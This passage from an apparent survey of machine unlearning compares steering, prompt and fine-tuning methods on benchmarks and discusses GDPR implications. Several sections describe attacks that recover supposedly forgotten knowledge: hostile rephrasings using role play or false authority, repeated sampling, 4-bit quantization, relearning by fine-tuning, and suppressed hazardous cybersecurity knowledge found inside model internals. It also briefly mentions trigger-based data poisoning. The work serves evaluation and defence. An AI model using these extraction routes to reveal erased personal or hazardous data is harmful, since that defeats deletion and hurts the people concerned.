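Gupta and colleagues conclude that prompt methods become less effective as the forget set grows. But the three splits have different numbers of questions (40, 200 and 400), and forget quality is a p-value. If the largest gap between the two models' curves stays at 0.15, the p-value is about 0.76 with 40 questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400. A method could therefore do equally well on every split and still appear to fail on the larger ones.

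Running the calculation backwards gives an estimate of the gap behind each published score. The last row gives the average gap between two independent samples from the same distribution.

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| AltPO | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| SPUL | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
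| ICUL | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Average by chance | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

SPUL's gap shrank as its forget quality fell. With only 40 questions, its gap of 0.14 on the largest split would have given a forget quality of about 0.83, so the falling scores are not evidence that prompt methods get worse with larger forget sets. The smaller gap isn't evidence that they improve either, because small samples produce large gaps by chance.

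However, sample size can't explain the difference between the methods on a single split. All six methods were tested on the same 400 questions in the 10% split, and the prompt methods SPUL and ICUL were about three to five times as far from the reference as NPO, SimNPO and AltPO.

The calculation also casts doubt on the good scores. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored above 0.9 all nine times, but if the test's assumptions held, even a perfect method would score that high only about one time in ten. The test assumes independent samples, but the two models answer the same questions, so their truth ratios tend to rise and fall together. This makes the gap between them smaller than it would be for independent samples, and the threshold easier to pass.

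The effect of sample size is even clearer for GUARD, which steers with a list of forbidden words. In tests by Deng and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, its forget quality, a p-value, was 0.16 on the smallest split, 0.00002 on the middle one and 0.0000006 on the largest. The implied gaps are roughly 0.25, 0.24 and 0.19. GUARD's word overlap with the forgotten answers stayed between 0.39 and 0.40, close to the reference's 0.40 to 0.41. The p-value therefore fell by a factor of almost 300,000 while the model's answers stayed about the same distance from the reference.

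### Steering against fine-tuning

Merchant and Levy used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TOFU's 10% split. They replaced forget quality with the harmonic mean of a forgetting score, a privacy score and utility, with the untouched model's utility set to 1. The forgetting score rises as the model reproduces less of the forget set.

| Method | Changes weights? | Aggregate | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
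|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained reference | – | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | No | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, by rank | No | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| ECO | No | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| ULD | No | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| δ-Unlearning | No | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| GUARD | No | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
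| Divergence Decoding, distilled | Yes | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| RMU | Yes | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| UNDIAL | Yes | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| LUNAR | Yes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

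Linear Divergence Decoding is close to the reference on all three parts of the aggregate. The rank-based version scores higher than the reference, but only because it forgets more than a retrained model would. The aggregate, like BLADE's combined score, therefore rewards excessive forgetting to some extent.

Methods that left the weights unchanged could still damage the model. δ-Unlearning kept 13% of the original utility, less than any weight-changing method in the table. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, which introduced the steering method EASE, independently found the same collapse. On TOFU's 10% split, δ-Unlearning lowered model utility to 0.03 on three Llama models. It did much less harm on the 1% split, where utility was between 0.41 and 0.48.

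The distilled version of Divergence Decoding changes the weights, but its aggregate of 0.73 is still higher than that of every other weight-changing method. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the correction that the two auxiliary models supply. Keeping the weights fixed adds a smaller benefit, raising the aggregate from 0.73 to 0.78.

GUARD and LUNAR have exactly the same forgetting and privacy scores as the untouched model, which suggests that neither worked properly in this set-up. GUARD acts while the model generates an answer, but these two scores depend mainly on the probabilities the model assigns to prepared text, so GUARD may not have affected them. In its developers' tests, GUARD did change the truth ratios.

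ECO's utility of 0.62 is also hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues measured no loss on TOFU. The utility score Merchant and Levy use includes a penalty for incoherent answers to forget questions, and corrupted prompts could easily produce such answers. Merchant and Levy don't report the penalty separately, so the loss of 0.38 could come from garbled text about forgotten authors, lost knowledge about retained ones, or both.

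Divergence Decoding did less well on MUSE's news articles. It was only slightly better than the strongest competing methods on questions about the articles, and less effective at preventing word-for-word copying. Merchant and Levy suggest that simple filters work well when the passage comes straight from the training text, while the auxiliary models help more with questions that need some understanding. The weaker result on copying matters in copyright disputes, where copying may be the main complaint.

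They also tested larger forget sets and successive requests on MUSE. All the methods except gradient difference held up equally well, within the margin of error. Fine-tuning did better here than in the original MUSE tests.

### The help of a small retrained model

One of the auxiliary models in Merchant and Levy's TOFU test was trained on exactly the retain set. It was in effect a one-billion-weight retrained reference, and Divergence Decoding used it to correct an eight-billion-weight model. Gradient difference and RMU also use retain data, so Divergence Decoding differed mainly in having a small working example of the model it was meant to approximate, rather than in the amount of data.

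Such an example takes little compute to produce on TOFU, but if a large model learned the target in pretraining, the retain set is the rest of the pretraining data. The model's developer could pretrain a small model without the target, at considerable cost, but a hospital that downloaded the model could not. Merchant and Levy's tests with auxiliaries from other model families don't show how much this matters, because they changed the family and not the retain data. Those auxiliaries all scored below NPO and RMU.

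Steering can work with a small part of the retain set, at least on TOFU. EASE uses only 400 of the 3,600 retain examples on TOFU's 10% split. With a one-billion-weight Llama model, its aggregate score was 0.62, the same as the reference's, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.56 for ULD. This aggregate leaves out privacy, so it isn't comparable with Merchant and Levy's.

EASE is sensitive to the choice of its second auxiliary, though. In a test on the 5% split, increasing the pool of candidates for this auxiliary from 200 to 500 examples, with all other settings unchanged, allowed closer matches to the forget set but lowered the aggregate from 0.56 to 0.22 and utility from 0.63 to 0.11. EASE's developers suggest that very close matches can make the correction too aggressive. An operator without a reference model would have trouble predicting when this happens.

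### Why one method gets different scores

SimNPO has almost the best forget quality on the 10% split in Gupta and colleagues' study, but the second-lowest aggregate score of the weight-changing methods in Merchant and Levy's. The different metrics might explain this contrast, since forget quality depends only on truth ratios, while the aggregate also includes copying, privacy and fluency. The two studies also use different base models.

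*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* allows a closer check because it reports forget quality for the same base model and split that Gupta and colleagues used. It reports 0.58 for NPO and 0.28 for SimNPO, whereas Gupta and colleagues reported 0.94 and 0.98. The metric and forget set were the same, so the discrepancy must come from the starting checkpoint, the tuning or some other part of the set-up. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it, because SimNPO's forget quality had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across three runs on Llama-2-7B.

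In the EASE study, EASE and NPO tied at 0.58 on forgetting for this model, but EASE had higher model utility, at 0.65 against 0.54. The model's utility before unlearning was 0.61. Gupta and colleagues obtained a clearly better forgetting score for NPO than EASE's 0.58, but with utility below 0.54. The outcome of the comparison can therefore depend on which team ran the fine-tuning.

On the 10% split, gradient ascent kept 87% of the model's utility in Merchant and Levy's study and none in Deng and colleagues' study. Learning rates probably account for some of this difference. Merchant and Levy tried eight learning rates and up to ten epochs for their fine-tuning baselines, and gradient ascent did best at 0.000002. Deng and colleagues kept the rate of the original fine-tuning, which was 0.00001 for Llama-2-7B, five times as high. The studies also used different models, so the learning rate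 may not be the whole cause, but a method's failure at one untuned learning rate is weak evidence against it.

Weight-preserving methods are just as sensitive to the set-up, above all to how the system decides when to intervene. Gupta and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both tested ICUL on Llama-3.2-3B with the 1% split. Gupta and colleagues measured a utility of 0.445. Deng and colleagues measured a utility identical to the untouched model's to four decimal places, which implies that the retain questions reached the model without the ICUL prompt. Deng and colleagues also assumed an output filter that makes no mistakes, and GUARD's classifier made none on the benchmark's original questions. The perfect utility of these three methods therefore resulted from the test set-up and does not predict what would happen with real users.

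Even two measures of closeness to the reference can disagree. In the EASE study, on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and ULD had 0.73, so SimNPO looks closer. But the KL divergence between each model's log truth ratios and the reference's was 0.27 for SimNPO and 0.05 for ULD, so ULD looks closer by that measure. EASE had the lowest divergence, 0.016, and a forget quality of 0.92. KL divergence is more sensitive to rare, extreme values than the test behind forget quality.

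### Real news, real books and larger models

The EASE study also compares both kinds on MUSE, with 7B models. The figures for ULD are averages of three runs.

| Model | News: copying | News: forgotten knowledge | News: retained knowledge | Books: copying | Books: forgotten knowledge | Books: retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
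| Retrained reference | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 46.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 50.1 | 22.0 | 30.1 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ULD | 4.0 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 52.1 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 49.9 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 57.7 |

Neither kind of method is better on both collections. On the news articles, EASE and NPO both come close to the reference's knowledge score, but EASE retains slightly more. On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO nearly matches the reference on forgotten knowledge, while EASE forgets far too much and also retains less than SimNPO.

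EASE also used different correction strengths for the two collections. With one setting for both, its forgotten-knowledge score rose to 40.7 on the news, which was further from the reference, and to 14.7 on the books, which was closer to it.

Deng and colleagues found that GUARD lowered knowledge of the forgotten news to 4.9, far below the reference's 33.1, with no loss on the retain set. In a separate test on the first Harry Potter novel, they compared the word overlap between each method's output and the book with that of a reference model. GUARD differed least from the reference, by 0.14, followed by the weight-changing method LLMU at 0.20, while a plain instruction differed by 0.49. However, the reference was ordinary Llama-2, which was probably pretrained on parts of the book, so matching it can't show that a model behaves as if it had never been trained on the novel.

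None of these four comparisons used a model with more than eight billion weights. The filters that Thaker and colleagues compared with RMU on hazardous biology ran on a 7B model. Liu and colleagues applied ECO to 100 models with up to 236 billion weights, and the larger ones needed no extra compute, so that method is at least practical at scale. It is uncertain how the two kinds of method would compare on a frontier model, where fine-tuning takes more compute but the model may also have more capacity to keep subjects separate.

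### The evidence by method

The table combines these four studies with ECO's original TOFU tests. Forgetting is the forget quality on TOFU's 10% split with Llama models. Damage is shown as the share of the untouched model's utility that remained, so 1.0 means no measured loss. The ranges cover different models and set-ups, and the studies don't all calculate utility the same way. Shares based on Gupta and colleagues' figures assume the untouched model's utility was 0.6.

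The table omits EASE's results for Llama-3.1-8B because they give the untouched model a forget quality of 0.02, while Deng and colleagues found about 10⁻¹⁶ for an untouched Llama-2 on this split. "No data" means none of these studies reports a usable figure.

| Method | Access needed | Forgetting | Utility kept | Real news or books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Gradients, writing weights | Below 0.01 | 0–0.9 | Destroyed the model on both |
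| Gradient difference | Gradients, writing weights | 0–0.68 | 0–1.0 | Near the reference on news, destroyed the model on books |
| NPO | Gradients, writing weights | 0.01–0.94 | 0.1–1.0 | Near the reference on news, severe damage on books |
| SimNPO | Gradients, writing weights | 0.28–0.98 | 0.9–1.0 | Little forgetting on news, near the reference on books |
| AltPO | Gradients, writing weights | 0.99 | About 0.8 | No data |
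| RMU | Gradients, writing weights | 0.58 | 0.7–0.8 | Partial forgetting on news, destroyed the model on books |
| UNDIAL | Gradients, writing weights | No data | 1.1 | No data |
| ICUL | Control of the prompt | Below 0.01 | 0.7–1.0 | Too much forgetting on news |
| SPUL | Gradients to prepare, embeddings to run | 0.001 | About 0.4 | No data |
| ECO | Input embeddings | Near 1, own test only | 0.6–1.0 | Own tests only |
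| GUARD | Logits and control of token choice | Below 0.001, own test only | 0.9–1.0 | Too much forgetting on news, own test only |
| Divergence Decoding | Logits for the whole vocabulary | No data | 1.0 | Slightly ahead on news questions, weaker against copying; no data on books |
| ULD | Logits for the whole vocabulary | 0.37–0.48 | 0.4–1.0 | Some damage on both |
| EASE | Logits for the whole vocabulary | 0.58–0.97, own test only | 1.0–1.1 | Near the reference on news questions, too much forgetting on books |
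| δ-Unlearning | Logits for the whole vocabulary | Below 0.001 | About 0.1 | No data |

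## Whether real forgetting requires changing the weights

Ren and colleagues write that removing knowledge from a model "inevitably requires modifying the model parameters". If they are right, a filter, prompt or steering method can hide what a model has learned but can never make it forget. The argument has three steps:

1. Unlearning means removing the forget set's influence on the model.
2. The weights hold that influence.
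3. A weight-preserving method leaves the weights as they were, so the influence remains and the method has not unlearned anything.

The conclusion follows only if "influence" means the same thing throughout. In the second step, it means a difference between the trained weights and the weights that training would have produced without the forget set. In the first step, it could also mean a difference in what the model does. An external correction can cancel a difference in behaviour without changing its cause, as glasses correct sight without changing the eye.

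The formal definitions differ on whether the weights must change. Exact unlearning compares distributions over weights, so a model whose weights never changed fails. Approximate unlearning may compare outputs instead. Ren and colleagues themselves define the general task in terms of outputs and list in-context unlearning (ICUL), which changes only the prompt, as one way to attempt it.

Ren and colleagues sort methods by their aim. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge, while suppression-intended methods restrict what the model outputs, even though it may still hold the knowledge. RMU and training a model to refuse both change the weights, but Ren and colleagues count them as suppression. They count gradient ascent and NPO as removal. Yoon and colleagues classify even these two as suppression, because they only make certain outputs less likely. On that stricter view,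 nearly every practical method for language models does not count as unlearning, whether or not it changes the weights.

### The case for a strict definition

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that match the retrained reference. They object when researchers promise deletion but report only that the model stopped giving certain answers, because readers then can't tell whether a method deletes information or only stops those answers. They don't object to filters or refusals themselves.

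The main example is a model trained on unauthorized solutions to mathematics problems. Suppose it now solves 60% of new problems, and a model retrained without the solutions would solve 45%. If the developer blocks every question in the forget set, a test on those questions finds no leak. But the model still solves 60% of new problems, and 15 points of that come from the unauthorized data.

Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability. To detect it, they recommend testing the model on problems outside the forget set and comparing its score with the reference's. In the example, the goal would be a score of 45%, and a model that could no longer do mathematics at all would also fail.

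This is a good objection to simple filters, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. The leftover skill is visible in the outputs, so a broad enough comparison would catch it. A steering method with an auxiliary model trained on the same solutions might also reduce the skill. A weight-changing method that only suppressed the listed answers would fail for the same reason as the filter.

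Data poisoning provides some evidence of such failures. An attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often left the bad behaviour in place when the forget set consisted entirely of planted examples.

The strict definition is hard to apply in practice because hardly anyone can retrain a frontier model to obtain the reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that a developer can use the best available substitute, such as the last copy saved before the model was trained on the forget set, and explain what it approximates. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each came with its own standard of evidence. Most methods that leave the weights unchanged would fit under "behaviour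 unlearning".

### Matching the reference's outputs

Someone who can only send prompts and read replies cannot distinguish a retrained model from a wrapped model that gives each reply with the same probability as the retrained one. Requiring the weights to change as well would make no difference that this person could observe.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, which introduced the steering method EASE, works out how accurate a correction must be. For a given prompt, let p_D(y) be the original model's probability for answer y, and p_R(y) the retrained reference's. The perfect correction is

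Δ(y) = log p_D(y) − log p_R(y),

because subtracting it from log p_D(y) leaves log p_R(y). An error that is the same for every answer does no harm, since it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If the remaining error is at most ε for every answer, then

e^(−2ε) ≤ p_steered(y) / p_R(y) ≤ e^(2ε).

One factor of e^ε comes from the error for the answer itself and the other from the rescaling. With ε = 0.05, each answer is at most about 10.5% more likely than under the reference. This guarantee for the answers to that prompt has the same form as the one borrowed from differential privacy, and it holds without any change to the weights.

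However, nobody can measure ε without the retrained reference model, and a developer who had that model could use it instead. EASE therefore comes with no claim to remove information from the weights or to provide a formal privacy certificate. Its stated goal is to approximate the reference model's predictions.

Chakrabarti and Baranwal, in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, make a bolder claim for leaving the weights unchanged. Their method alters a model's inputs so that it stops recognizing chosen subclasses but still recognizes others within the same broader class. They prove conditions under which this achieves what they call "functional forgetting", and they describe the approach as aligned with regulation. The proof doesn't carry over to language models, because it relies on a classifier's fixed list of possible outputs, and a chatbot can reveal a fact in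 countless phrasings. They also call the result forgetting "without unlearning", which accepts Yoon and colleagues' use of the word "unlearning".

The two sides disagree less than their terms suggest. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding the information is often enough when the only goal is to control outputs. The remaining dispute is about what happens when someone does more than read outputs.

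### Theft, insiders and later training

Someone who steals the weights of a wrapped model gets everything the wrapper was hiding, while the weights of a retrained model reveal nothing about the forget set beyond what the rest of the training data contains. The same is true if the developer later publishes the weights. Even if the two models' outputs match closely, that offers no protection once the wrapper is gone.

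An engineer at the company who can query the bare model can look up a person whom the public service refuses to discuss, without stealing anything. The company's access controls and audit logs reduce this risk but leave the model unchanged. Someone who asked the company to forget them may reasonably object that its staff can still look them up.

Later fine-tuning is a less obvious problem because it involves no wrongdoing. If a company trains its model further every few months, starting from the unchanged weights, each new version inherits the forget set's influence. A soft prompt or correction strength fitted to the old version may not suit the new one, so the company has to refit the wrapper, which requires keeping the forget set or something derived from it. The influence can also spread if the company uses the model without the wrapper to write training data for another model, whereas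 a model retrained without the forget set would not pass on that influence in either case.

A wrapped model can therefore replace the retrained reference as a service, but not as a file to share or a starting point for further training. Weight-changing methods do better on these tests only if the new weights have lost the knowledge. The three-step argument doesn't establish this. Its conclusion is that changing the weights is necessary, though people easily assume that it is also enough.

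### Hostile questions after weight-changing unlearning

Gupta and colleagues tested that assumption on the models from their comparison of prompts and fine-tuning. They examined the four weight-changing methods, all of which had passed the forget-quality test. They had another language model rewrite the 40 questions of TOFU's smallest split in eight hostile styles, such as role play and false claims of authority. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

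By this measure, the questions recovered answers in 72.8% of attempts after NPO, 74.7% after SimNPO, 75.3% after AltPO and 84.3% after RMU, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Each figure covers 320 replies, so NPO reduced the number of successful recoveries only from 280 to 233. The style of question mattered greatly. Multiple-choice questions succeeded in 45% to 70% of attempts, while one style reached 95% against RMU. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes this as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery.

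Some of the recoveries are beyond doubt, because nobody could guess the answers from the questions. One model repeated a 27-word answer about how an invented author's parents had shaped his style, and another named the French literary prize that an invented author had won.

The percentages are much less certain. The judge's scores had a 0.92 correlation with word overlap with the correct answer, so a false answer in the right form can easily pass the 0.2 threshold. One answer from SimNPO's model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored it 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge's three errors were two false answers it counted as recoveries and a true answer it scored 0.190.

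The results also lack a retrained model for comparison, which may be their largest weakness. In the example that Gupta and colleagues chose to illustrate recovery, the model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on information about him might well guess this from his name. It might also guess that he is male, which the judge scored at 0.953. If a retrained model had a rate of, say, 60% on this test, most of the 72.8% for NPO would reflect guessing and shared wording.

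The test used one model with three billion weights and questions about only two authors. Gupta and colleagues left out the prompt-based methods, SPUL and ICUL, because these methods' forget quality falls to almost zero on larger forget sets. But both methods had passed on the split used for the hostile questions. The results therefore show that changing the weights gave little protection, but they do not show whether a prompt would have given better or worse protection.

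Ordinary questions in seven other languages produced far fewer recoveries, 33 in 1,116 attempts (2.95%). The low rate may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Gupta and colleagues counted a recovery here when word overlap with the correct answer exceeded 0.3, rather than using the judge's scores, and a correct answer in another script shares few words with an English one. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese produced no recoveries.

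### Repeated sampling

Many tests of unlearning check only the model's most likely reply, but chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. *Leak@k* measures how likely the forgotten information is to appear at least once in k replies to the same question. On the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, almost all existing methods that looked successful when judged by the most likely reply leaked the information under ordinary random sampling.

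An unlearned model can still reveal the true answer if a small probability of giving it remains. If the true answer has a 2% chance in each reply, it will almost never be the most likely one, but the probability that it appears at least once in 100 independent replies is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A service with many users generates that many replies without anyone attacking it.

The right level is again above zero. A reference model that guesses the answer 1% of the time would also produce it at least once in about 63% of batches of 100 replies. Someone who sees all 100 replies also may not know which one is true unless the model keeps repeating it.

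### Compression and further training

Developers often quantize a model before distributing it, which means compressing it by storing each weight in fewer bits. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2024 finding by Zhang et al. (not the team behind NPO) that storing weights in 4 bits brought back a substantial part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

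Rounding could explain why compressing an unlearned model to four bits can restore the removed knowledge. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the available values near a weight are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and unlearning moves the weight from 0.81 to 0.83, both versions round to 0.8. When this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original. A developer could therefore test an unlearned model, find no leaks, compress it and accidentally release the knowledge.

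Further training can also bring knowledge back. Another LessWrong post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, argues that most methods suppress a behaviour while barely changing the weights, so a little fine-tuning can restore it. Reconnecting what is still there is much easier than learning it for the first time.

Recovery through training is hard to interpret because the training may itself teach the missing facts. A 2024 experiment avoided this problem, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Researchers trained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from those facts. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the training could not have taught these other facts, they must still have been in the weights.

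*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites evidence that hostile prompts tend to recover no more than fine-tuning does. If that holds generally, a developer could test a method by fine-tuning and treat the result as a worst case for users who can only send text. A wrapped model would do badly on this test because anyone who can fine-tune it has the original weights, but users who can only send text can't fine-tune it.

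### Evidence from inside unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for WMDP's cybersecurity material inside published models that had been made to unlearn it, instead of trying to extract it with prompts. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

One test changed only the scoring method. The usual WMDP score depends on which letter the model picks, from A to D, and by that measure some of the models were close to guessing. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. These models had apparently lost more of their ability to choose the right letter than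 of the knowledge behind it.

Shone and Dunlap found that training had hidden the answers in two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text disrupted the internal calculations, somewhat like a planted trigger. The methods that looked best on the letter test worked this way. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (which is designed to resist tampering), the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was then suppressed near the output. Undoing a small part of the internal change restored much of the knowledge. For two of the methods, the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

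The second mechanism resembles a filter built into the weights. Unlike an ordinary filter, it is copied along with the model file, which gives some protection against a casual user but little against an expert.

Nine of the 23 models did not keep the correct answer in first place on most questions, so unlearning may sometimes do more than hide knowledge. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, also on LessWrong, removed the internal signal associated with refusal to test a suspicion that some unlearned models had merely learned to refuse. In the one model that allowed a proper test, a variant of RMU, accuracy on hazardous biology did not recover, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. This rules out simple refusal as the explanation for that model, but not the other ways of hiding knowledge that Shone and Dunlap describe.

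### Logit subtraction under hostile prompts

In November 2026, *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* compared weight-changing methods with logit subtraction on the same 40 TOFU questions that Gupta and colleagues used. Its hostile prompts reminded the model of other facts about the forgotten author, in a single message or over a short conversation. The table shows word overlap with the forgotten answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

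| Model | Changes weights? | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Retrained reference | – | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.486 | 0.544 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| ULD | No | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| EASE | No | 0.238 | 0.251 |

SimNPO gave almost no protection, while ULD and EASE, which subtract logits and leave the weights unchanged, revealed the least. So a method can resist hostile prompts better without changing the weights than another does by changing them. The EASE paper concludes more broadly that training-based unlearning is "brittle", but NPO, which is also training-based, held up too and did about as well as ULD in the conversation.

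The retrained reference complicates the ranking because its overlap was still above 0.4, even though it had never seen the two authors. The prompts gave away useful facts, and many answers share the same wording. The model trained with gradient difference came closest to the reference. EASE and ULD were well below it, which is desirable for keeping a secret but overshoots if the goal is to match retraining. The reference's high overlap also supports the suspicion that guessing inflated the recovery rates of Gupta and colleagues.

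EASE's own developers ran these tests on one small forget set, sending every prompt through the complete system, including its auxiliary models. Someone with only the main model's weights would have the unmodified model in the first row.

### What data-protection law asks of a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased when, for example, the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Ren and colleagues see both laws as reasons to develop unlearning. Neither law sets a technical standard for forgetting, and Article 17 doesn't mention AI models, weights or filters.

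How Article 17 of the GDPR applies to a model depends first on whether the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data as such. On that view, people can direct an erasure request at the inputs and outputs of a chatbot but not at the model inside it, so controlling the outputs may be all the law can require.

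The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different line in a December 2024 opinion. It held that authorities can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use. A filter helps protect against queries, but not against direct extraction by someone who holds the weights. The Board also recognized that the risk depends on who can reach the model, so a model that counts as anonymous on a closed company server might not if its weights are released publicly.

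The opinion mentions output filters among the measures that can reduce harm to individuals when an authority weighs a developer's interests against theirs. But neither the Board nor the Hamburg authority accepted a filter as erasure for a model that contains personal data. For models developed with unlawfully processed data, the opinion allows authorities to order the deletion of part or all of the dataset, or of the model itself.

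In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, as well as the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts. Deleting a model avoids the question of whether its weights still contain the data, but it would be a drastic response to one person's request if the model was trained on much of the web. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) considers privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because removal requests concern specific, identifiable data and not a broad capability.
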